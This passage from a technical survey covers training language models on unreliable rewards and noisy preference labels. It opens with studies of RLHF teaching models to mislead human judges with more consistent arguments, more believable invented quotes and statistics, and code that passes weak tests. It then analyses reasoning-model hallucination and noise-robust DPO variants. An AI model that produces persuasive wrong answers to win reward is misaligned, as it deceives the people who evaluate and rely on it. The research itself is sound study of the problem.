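Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which was easy to spot. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotes and statistics more believable. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests that the students wrote. (The programming reward belongs with outcome rewards, since it runs tests and never reads an argument. Its fault is that two easy tests let many wrong programs through.)

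When the team trained on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs and the wrong ones misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty rewards were the cause. For a while, the paper was a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the setup was very unusual. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The policy received only the start of the story, cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model could usually identify the right answer, so training could improve little except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the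 policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both models the full story and had the policy reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So access to the full story explains most of the gain, while something else in the new setup removed the decline.

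*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that many companies cut long inputs, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a person with no time to check it. That fairly describes some labelling work, but the original paper didn't mention the choice, and its human judges could see the story.

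The critique covers one of the three setups, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. Their improved policy still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers are. The original result still supports a narrower but useful conclusion. Training against a scorer that can't check an answer can make wrong answers more convincing to people who can. Even with the full text, a scorer may be unable to check an answer to a hard question, especially if it scores a solution mostly by its internal coherence and largely ignores the question.

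### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Developers train reasoning models largely on outcome rewards, so if those rewards spread faulty steps, such steps should appear in these models' reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025), first posted as *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argues that they do. The paper compares six pairs of models, including DeepSeek-V3 with R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B. In the other four pairs, the reasoning model is a small Qwen or Llama model fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning.

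The reasoning model, R1, did worse than V3 on all three tests: TruthfulQA, its Chinese counterpart HalluQA, and HaluEval-QA, which asks the model to pick the true answer from two candidates. R1 scored 45.2% on TruthfulQA, against 53.0% for V3, and 51.8% on HaluEval-QA, against 70.6% for V3.

Some of the other scores are suspiciously low. Guessing would get about 50% on HaluEval-QA, but QwQ-32B got 29.6% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning got 11.6%. Ignorance alone doesn't put a model that far below chance. Many of the outputs may have been incomplete or in the wrong format, which would count as hallucination here. Another pair in the same paper shows the opposite pattern, with OpenAI's o1 beating GPT-4o on all three tests (70.2% to 62.6% on HaluEval-QA, for example).

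To find the cause, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA responses where V3 was right and R1 was wrong. Most of the failures came from a false step in the reasoning. The next most common were answers that contradicted correct reasoning, and in others R1 reached the right answer but abandoned it as it kept reasoning. Li and Ng suspect that outcome rewards are the cause, because these ignore intermediate steps. But every R1 response in this sample ended in a wrong answer, which an outcome reward would have penalised. Testing their suspicion would require counting how many responses with right answers contain false steps and checking whether that share grows during training.

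Their theory has a similar gap. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer, which earns 1, while a wrong one earns 0. If $G$ is the length of the gradient for a right answer, the variance of the training signal from one sample is about

$$p(1-p)\,G^2.$$

Li and Ng call this variance extremely high when $p$ is small. It shrinks towards zero as $p$ does, but the square of the average signal, $p^2G^2$, shrinks faster. The ratio of the variance to that square is $(1-p)/p$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 99 at $p = 0.01$, so on hard questions the signal is mostly noise. They add that a policy has to keep trying varied answers to find the rewarded one, which increases the risk of false ones. If it always gives the same wrong answer, its reward and gradient are both zero, so training doesn't change it.

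The points about noise and zero gradients explain why training might fail to remove an error, but not why it would add new ones. The point about variety could explain an increase in errors, but several studies surveyed in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. None of the three theorems involves a right answer with wrong steps.

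Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a different conclusion for models with full post-training. They tested factual recall on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard questions, and on 17,944 easier ones from TriviaQA. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with reasoning training. For Qwen3-32B, it instead compares the same model with its reasoning mode off and on.

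| Model | Reasoning training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| MiMo-7B → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
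| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 distillation | Examples only | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

All four models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning improved on both tests. Models trained with only one of these stages mostly lost accuracy. They were more likely to repeat the same flawed idea in different words, or to give a final answer that didn't match their reasoning.

So the two papers agree about models that only imitate R1's reasoning, which appear in four of the six pairs Li and Ng compared. They disagree about R1 itself, but both could be right, because accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a false answer. A model that abstains less can therefore give more right answers and more false ones, as Llama did when trained with TruthRL's two-way reward. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain. Counting right,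 false and withheld answers separately for V3 and R1 on the same questions would probably resolve much of the disagreement.

Two benchmarks from 2026 help separate the effects of reasoning training from those of reasoning itself. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and counts any answer that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. The two open reasoning models tested hallucinated more than general-purpose models, but more reasoning effort didn't raise the rate. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small simulated worlds. In the grid-based worlds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave false answers 7.2% of the time without extended thinking and 7.7% with it. With thinking, its error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.1% on things it could see directly, but rose from 19.7% to 24.0% on predicting the effects of events.

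Longer reasoning therefore doesn't seem to cause much extra hallucination by itself. If reasoning models do hallucinate more, their training is the more likely cause. But these two tests can't confirm that, because they varied the amount of reasoning without changing the model's weights.

### Labels for single steps

The obvious way to fix wrong steps is to score each one. A process reward model learns to do this from solutions with labeled steps. Developers can pay people to label every step, which is reliable but expensive. They can ask a language model to do it, which brings back the problems of LLM judges. Or they can use rollouts, where the policy finishes the solution several times from a given step and code counts how many attempts reach the stored answer. The step's label is then the share of attempts that succeed, or 1 if any attempt succeeds.

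Rollouts need no human work beyond the stored answer, but they measure whether the policy can still reach that answer after a step, not whether the step is valid. Suppose the policy follows the false step "4 − 7 = 3" with the cancelling error 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts reaches 13 is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so the false step almost always gets a positive label. If the policy succeeds only 5% of the time after a sound first step in a very hard problem, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the sound step usually gets a negative label.

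Labeling each step with its share of successful rollouts doesn't solve this, because with more rollouts the labels settle at 0.30 for the false step and 0.05 for the sound one, which is the wrong order. A fairer method compares the success rate just before a step with the rate just after it. But if a good step raises the rate from 4% to 5%, it takes about 3,400 rollouts from each point before the difference is twice its standard error. The noise is again instance-dependent, and it is worst on hard problems, where a reward for steps would be most useful.

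### What step rewards add

Li and Ng tested a step reward for factual questions, which avoids rollouts by comparing each sentence with text from Wikipedia. A small verifier gives sentence $z_j$ a score $f(z_j)$ of 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(z_j),$$

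where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO turns this into an advantage $A$ for the response, and the method, called FSPO, then corrects the advantage sentence by sentence. If $A$ is positive, a contradicted sentence gets $-A$ instead. If $A$ is negative, a supported sentence gets $-A$, so training makes it more likely although the response as a whole did badly. A mistake by the verifier can therefore completely reverse a sentence's credit. FARCA, the method that assigns credit to single claims, limits this damage by giving less weight to doubtful verdicts.

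The training data combined 2,000 factual questions with about 8,000 maths problems, which were graded only on the final answer. The table shows scores in percent before and after training.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
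| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

Much of this may come from ordinary reinforcement learning, and on HaluEval-QA some of it may come from learning the answer format, since two of the models started well below chance. Better evidence comes from a comparison on the Qwen base model with the same data, where FSPO beat GRPO with only the answer reward on both HaluEval-QA and MATH-500. FSPO also beat a version that added the step scores to the total but did not adjust the advantages, so giving each sentence its own credit seems to matter. HaluEval-QA scores improved with more factual data up to 2,000 questions, but 4,000 and 8,000 gave mediocre results.

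FSPO rewards true sentences, though, even when the reasoning that connects them is invalid. An argument that glass flows could cite two true statements, that gravity pulls on glass and that old panes are often thicker at the bottom. The verifier would reward both without checking whether the conclusion follows.

Other tests of finer-grained rewards, including FARCA's in 2026, have found modest gains. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) reported that process reward models helped to rerank solutions, but that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation.

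Better reasoning steps may also improve final answers less than expected. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on synthetic tasks in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on valid reasoning, and often reached right answers through invalid steps. If that holds more widely, a developer who judges a step reward by final accuracy could discard one that had made the reasoning sounder. To detect the improvement, someone would have to check the steps of solutions that end in the right answer.

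## Learning from labels that may be wrong

Most of the repairs described so far correct the scorer or the labels. Other methods keep the labels but change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. How well each method works depends on its assumptions about which labels are wrong.

### The same error rate everywhere

The simplest assumption is random label noise with a single error rate $e$. As before, let $m$ be the DPO margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss on the pair. If the two responses swap places, the loss becomes $\ell(-m)$. Conservative DPO, or cDPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

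$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}}(m) = (1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m).$$

cDPO is a form of label smoothing, a standard way to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident. The plain DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows, but the cDPO loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$, or 1.66 for $e = 0.16$. A policy that memorises a mislabelled pair therefore stops at that margin. The drawback is that cDPO also limits the margin on correctly labelled pairs. In a large group of similar pairs with 16% wrong labels, plain DPO settles at a margin of 1.66 in favour of the better response, while cDPO settles at 1.00, because it adds reversed preferences to data that already contains some.

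Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the swapped loss instead. Their method is called rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}.$$

The aim is for the average loss over noisy labels to equal the ordinary DPO loss on clean ones. To check this, let $m$ now be the margin in favour of the truly better response. The label is right with probability $1-e$ and wrong with probability $e$, so the average is

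$$(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(m) + e\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}(-m) = \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]\,\ell(m)}{1-2e} = \ell(m).$$

The terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$.

The correction also changes how much each pair affects the policy. At a margin of 2 in favour of the better response, a mislabelled pair has 7.4 times the weight of a correctly labelled one under plain DPO, but 3.1 times under rDPO with $e = 0.16$. At this margin, the 84% of labels that are right can outweigh the 16% that are wrong under rDPO, but not under plain DPO.

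Noise still has a cost. For a simplified policy, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. Matching the guarantee for clean labels therefore takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs. That is 2.2 times as many at 16% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Why one rate fails on hard prompts

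In the earlier example, 5% of the labels on easy prompts were wrong and 60% of those on hard prompts, for an average of 16%. Suppose a developer knows that average exactly and sets $e = 0.16$. In a group where a fraction $w$ of labels are wrong, the average rDPO loss gives the wrong direction a weight of

$$\frac{w-e}{1-2e}.$$

For the hard prompts this is 0.44/0.68, or about 0.65, compared with 0.60 under plain DPO. The table shows where each loss settles. A negative margin means the policy has learned to favour the worse response.

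| Loss | Easy prompts: weight on the wrong direction | Easy prompts: final margin | Hard prompts: weight on the wrong direction | Hard prompts: final margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
| cDPO | 0.19 | 1.42 | 0.57 | −0.27 |
| rDPO | −0.16 | No limit | 0.65 | −0.61 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss that is unbiased under random noise gives a margin of −0.61 here, which multiplies the odds of the worse response by about 430. Plain DPO multiplies them by nearly 60, and cDPO by 15.

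Neither correction can fix the hard prompts, because both only rescale the distance from an even split. cDPO multiplies $w - \tfrac12$ by $1-2e$, and rDPO divides it by the same number, so if the majority favors the wrong response, it still does after either correction.

### Trusting pairs that the policy already fits

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid setting a noise rate. Their method, Dr.DPO, uses the loss

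$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big],$$

where $\beta'$ is a new setting, separate from DPO's $\beta$. The loss multiplies each pair's usual weight by a factor proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$, which is larger when the policy agrees with the label. At $\beta' = 1$, a mislabelled pair at $m = -2$ pulls exactly as hard as a correct pair at $m = 2$. Smaller values discount the mislabelled pair further, and very large ones bring back plain DPO.

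Dr.DPO gives more weight to the pairs that the policy fits well. The paper describes this as distributionally robust optimisation, which means optimising against the worst case, but a worst-case loss would give more weight to the pairs that the policy fits badly. Dr.DPO's weighting is sensible if most of the badly fitted pairs are mislabelled, though it assumes that the policy has learned the right preference.

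The stalling calculation shows what happens otherwise. For $\beta' > 1$, a group with a fraction $w$ of wrong labels settles at a margin of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 1/\beta'}\,\log\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

At $\beta' = 2$ every margin doubles, so the margin on the hard prompts ends up at −0.81 instead of −0.41. At $\beta' = 1$ or below, the policy never stops moving towards whichever response most labels favour.

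### Flips that follow a pattern

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, tested Dr.DPO on noise of this kind. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two versions of HH-RLHF, one with some labels flipped at random and one with some labels flipped according to response length so that the data favoured shorter answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each trained model ranked correctly. GAPO is their own method.

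| Labels flipped | Random: DPO | Random: Dr.DPO | Random: GAPO | By length: DPO | By length: Dr.DPO | By length: GAPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

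Dr.DPO beat plain DPO at every rate of random flips. When labels were flipped by length, it was well ahead at 10%, but from 20% onwards it fell below plain DPO and even below the 50% expected from guessing. Amplifying a wrong majority would produce this pattern, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Plain DPO scored lower at 10% than at 20%, so single differences may be partly chance, but Dr.DPO trailed by 5 to 7 points at all three of the higher rates.

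GAPO assumes that wrong labels produce fragile margins. For each batch, it moves the policy's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, then measures how far each pair's margin falls. Pairs with a large drop get less weight. As more labels were flipped, GAPO's performance degraded more gradually than Dr.DPO's, but with 40% flipped it only tied with plain DPO. Low weight was also a weak sign of a wrong label. With 20% of labels flipped at random, only 30.1% of those in the lowest-weighted fifth of the data were flipped, compared with 16.9% in the highest-weighted fifth.

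### Comparing a label with its neighbours

SelectiveRM, the method by Pan and colleagues, is a way to train reward models on single responses labelled good or bad. It assumes that similar responses usually deserve similar labels. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector $z_i$. If response $i$ has label $r_i$ and the reward model predicts $\hat r_j$ for response $j$, the cost of matching the two is

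$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $\ell$ is now the loss between a label and a prediction. At each step, an algorithm finds the cheapest way to match labels with predictions. Ordinary optimal transport, the mathematics behind this matching, would have to use every label. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction $\kappa$ of the total, so it can leave out labels that conflict with the predictions for all similar responses. The reward model then trains on the matched part. The best $\kappa$ was roughly one minus the noise rate.

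Suppose ten responses repeat the false story about flowing glass in similar words. If nine are labeled "bad", the matching will tend to drop the tenth. But if six are labeled "good", it will tend to drop some of the four correctly labeled ones.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets with little estimated noise of their own and measured the squared error on untouched test labels.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
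| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best existing noise-handling method | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without the similarity term | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving out poor matches. Comparing responses by similarity adds less, and the method only slightly outperforms the best of 15 existing ones. The reward model in these tests was a three-layer network using vectors from FsfairX, itself a reward model. Those vectors could have made the flipped labels easier to spot, but the error also fell by 24–30% with vectors from general Qwen and Llama models.

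The team also used the resulting reward models to train policies with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, rose from 0.727 with ordinary reward training to 0.745 with SelectiveRM. On a second test, FFT, it rose from 0.217 to 0.268.

### Learning the weights

In principle, the right weights can undo any pattern of noise. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start from the margin at which DPO settles. If a fraction $\tilde p$ of the recorded labels favour response A, and those labels have weight $g_A$ while the labels for B have weight $g_B$, the margin in favour of A is

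$$\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} + \log\frac{g_A}{g_B}.$$

Weighting the labels recovers the margin that clean labels would give only if the ratio of the weights cancels the effect of the noise. If 95% of careful labellers would choose the true answer to a hard question, but only 40% of the recorded labels are for it, each label for the true answer needs 28.5 times the weight of a label for the false one. Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, tuning the weights to minimise the loss on a second, clean dataset finds these ratios, even if the noise varies from pair to pair.

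Few developers have such a dataset, so the practical method uses a consistency test instead. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, then tunes a small weighting network so that the policy's preference stays the same for both wordings. The proof doesn't cover this substitute, and a policy that prefers the flowing-glass story however the question is worded would pass the test. The experiments, on summaries and dialogue, used only randomly flipped labels, and the gains were larger at medium and high noise rates.

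### Reversed and uninformative pairs

If a label is probably wrong, training can reverse it instead of giving it less weight. *RE-PO*, a method from 2026, estimates how likely each label is to be right and divides the weight between the recorded order and its reverse. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also covers cases where neither order is worth learning, as when both answers to the window-pane question make the same false claim.

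PLC-DPO computes each pair's margin, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. The result, $z$, is high when the policy agrees with the label more strongly than usual. The method then scores three explanations for the label:

$$\text{clean: } \log\pi_c + \frac{z}{\tau}, \qquad \text{flipped: } \log\pi_f - \frac{z}{\tau}, \qquad \text{tie: } \log\pi_t - \frac{|z|}{\tau_t}.$$

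The $\pi$ terms are starting weights, and $\tau$ and $\tau_t$ control how strongly $z$ counts. Converting the scores into shares $q_c$, $q_f$ and $q_t$ that add up to 1 gives the loss

$$q_c\,\ell(m) + q_f\,\ell(-m) + q_t\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big).$$

The last term is lowest at a margin of zero, so it discourages a strong preference in either direction. Training begins with plain DPO and phases in the corrected loss, mostly for pairs where one explanation is clearly the most likely.

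The team trained several models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets and compared their answers with those of models trained with plain DPO on the same data. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons, and the next-best method, rDPO, won 55.5%. *ROPO* (2024), which gives less weight to uncertain labels and filters out suspected noise, was a close second on the original UltraFeedback data but averaged only 46.7% overall.

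Much of this advantage depends on which model judges the answers. The main judge was the Llama-based Skywork reward model. Because open reward models can be biased, the team also had a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge some of the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on the 80 questions of the Vicuna chat test, the Skywork model preferred PLC-DPO's answers to plain DPO's 76.9% of the time, while Claude preferred them 61.3% of the time.

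Cho, Ahn and Yun also flipped UltraFeedback labels at random and compared the resulting models with one trained by plain DPO on the original labels. With 30% of labels flipped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO still won 61.9% of comparisons on Vicuna. ROPO won 56.9%, Dr.DPO 33.8% and rDPO 26.9%. rDPO's low score is surprising because the method was designed for random flips. But the paper's list of baselines cites a different method under that name, which corrects DPO for length, so it isn't certain which one the team ran.

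The method treats far more labels as wrong than the researchers flipped. When they flipped 5% of the labels, the "flipped" explanation received 26.5% of the weight, and when they flipped 30%, it received 47.0%. Some of the original labels were also wrong, but probably fewer than a fifth of them. This may be because the method compares each margin with a running average, so it can flag a pair even when the policy slightly favors the response labeled as better.

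Reversing labels matters more than recognising ties. In a test with the smallest model, removing the "flipped" explanation lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the "tie" explanation lowered it to 57.6%. Ties mattered more when the team replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally scored responses. Against plain DPO, PLC-DPO then won 68.5% of comparisons and RE-PO won 51.6%.

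All this evidence about a label comes from the policy's own margin. So on prompts where 60% of the labels are wrong, the initial stage of plain DPO would teach the policy the wrong preference, and the correction would then tend to reverse the correct labels.

### Being cautious about contested labels

A preference label sometimes comes with evidence about its own reliability, such as a split vote or a judge's stated probability. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, use this evidence in a method called DPO-PRO. If a share $q$ of the votes favour response A, the loss replaces $q$ with

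$$\hat p = q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

choosing the sign that goes against the policy's current preference and keeping the result between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 0.03$, a policy that agrees with the majority learns from a 60% vote as if it were 51.5%, and from a 95% vote as if it were 91%. With only one vote per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to plain DPO.

The team trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to define the true preferences and score the results. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the trained model's response scored higher than the dataset's chosen one.

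| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho$ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho$ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO does best at all noise levels on this kind of measure, but Dr.DPO does better at 30% noise. The most cautious setting helps when most labels are wrong, because it learns less from them, but it lowers accuracy when most are right. On the hard prompts in the earlier example, this caution would help only if the votes were split. When a judge is confidently wrong, $q$ is close to 0 or 1, and its labels receive almost no correction.

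Other methods hedge across a range of possible preference models. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy pessimistically against a set of plausible reward models. It reports results similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and significantly better ones on biased data, which is encouraging for cases where label errors follow a pattern. The approach presumably needs at least one reward model in the set that doesn't share the bias. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) hedges over a range of preferences because the eventual users may want different things from the people who labelled the data.

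### Reward models that report their uncertainty

When a reward model makes the labels, it can also flag the less reliable ones. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares common methods for doing this. One is an ensemble, which adds several small networks to the same language model and trains each to predict the reward. The average of their predictions is the score $r$, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty $u$. Another, the Laplace approximation, estimates how far the reward model's parameters could vary while still fitting the data, and derives $u$ from that. Both methods give an interval $r \pm ku$, where $k$ sets the width.

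A ranking counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Suppose the responses score 2.0 and 0.8. If $ku$ is 0.5 for both, the intervals run from 1.5 to 2.5 and from 0.3 to 1.3, so a developer could keep the pair. If $ku$ is 0.7 for both, the intervals overlap, and the developer could drop the pair or ask a person to label it. In reinforcement learning, subtracting a multiple of $u$ from the reward discourages the policy from producing responses whose scores are uncertain.

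*RewardUQ* separately counts the harmful cases, where a ranking is confident and wrong, and penalises them when it compares models. The size of the reward model and the model it was trained from mattered most. Most earlier studies started from general pretrained models, and many would probably have done better with one already tuned for scoring.

These intervals measure uncertainty from too little data, so they don't reveal a consistent labelling error. If 60% of the labels on hard prompts are wrong, every network in the ensemble learns the same reversed preference, and more labels from the same source narrow the intervals around it. Those pairs then pass the filter without human review. Some reward models also predict how noisy the labels are, which could flag a 60–40 split as contested. That signal disappears if the labels came from a scorer that made the same mistake every time.

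### A better loss or better labels

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from labels that researchers flipped themselves, usually at random, in training runs with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Random errors are the easiest to handle because the labels on similar pairs are mostly right. The test with labels flipped by length is an exception, but length is easy to measure and has little to do with whether an answer is true. None of these experiments concentrated the wrong labels on hard factual questions.

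Results differ on whether clean labels or a robust loss helps more when labels are flipped at random. Cho, Kim and Kim trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, scored 32.1% with the original labels and 25.1% with 20% of them flipped. GAPO, a robust method, scored 27.8% with the flipped labels. Switching from SimPO to GAPO therefore gained 2.7 points, while undoing the flips would have gained 7.0. In their Pythia test, also with 20% random flips, the robust method helped more. Switching from plain DPO to GAPO gained 2.0 points of ranking accuracy, while undoing the flips would have gained only 0.4.

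The best way to spend a labelling budget depends on the type of noise. Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 labels, each with a 25% chance of being wrong at random. By the formula $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the error rate, 3,000 pairs labelled once each are worth about 750 clean pairs. Taking the majority of three labels on each of 1,000 pairs reduces the error rate to 16%, but those pairs are worth only about 470 clean ones. So if new pairs are cheap to generate, it is better to label more pairs once than to label fewer pairs three times.

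On hard prompts where each label is wrong 60% of the time, collecting more pairs only makes the reversed preference more certain, and a majority of three votes is wrong 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues argue that collecting more data is unlikely to remove noise from preferences, because people are inconsistent and disagree. That is reasonable for matters of taste, but a labeller with a good reference can look up whether glass flows at room temperature. In the example with 16% wrong labels, the hard prompts are a fifth of the data and contain three quarters of the errors, so correctly relabelling only those prompts would cut the error rate to 4%. F-DPO's factuality-based label swap was a repair of this kind.
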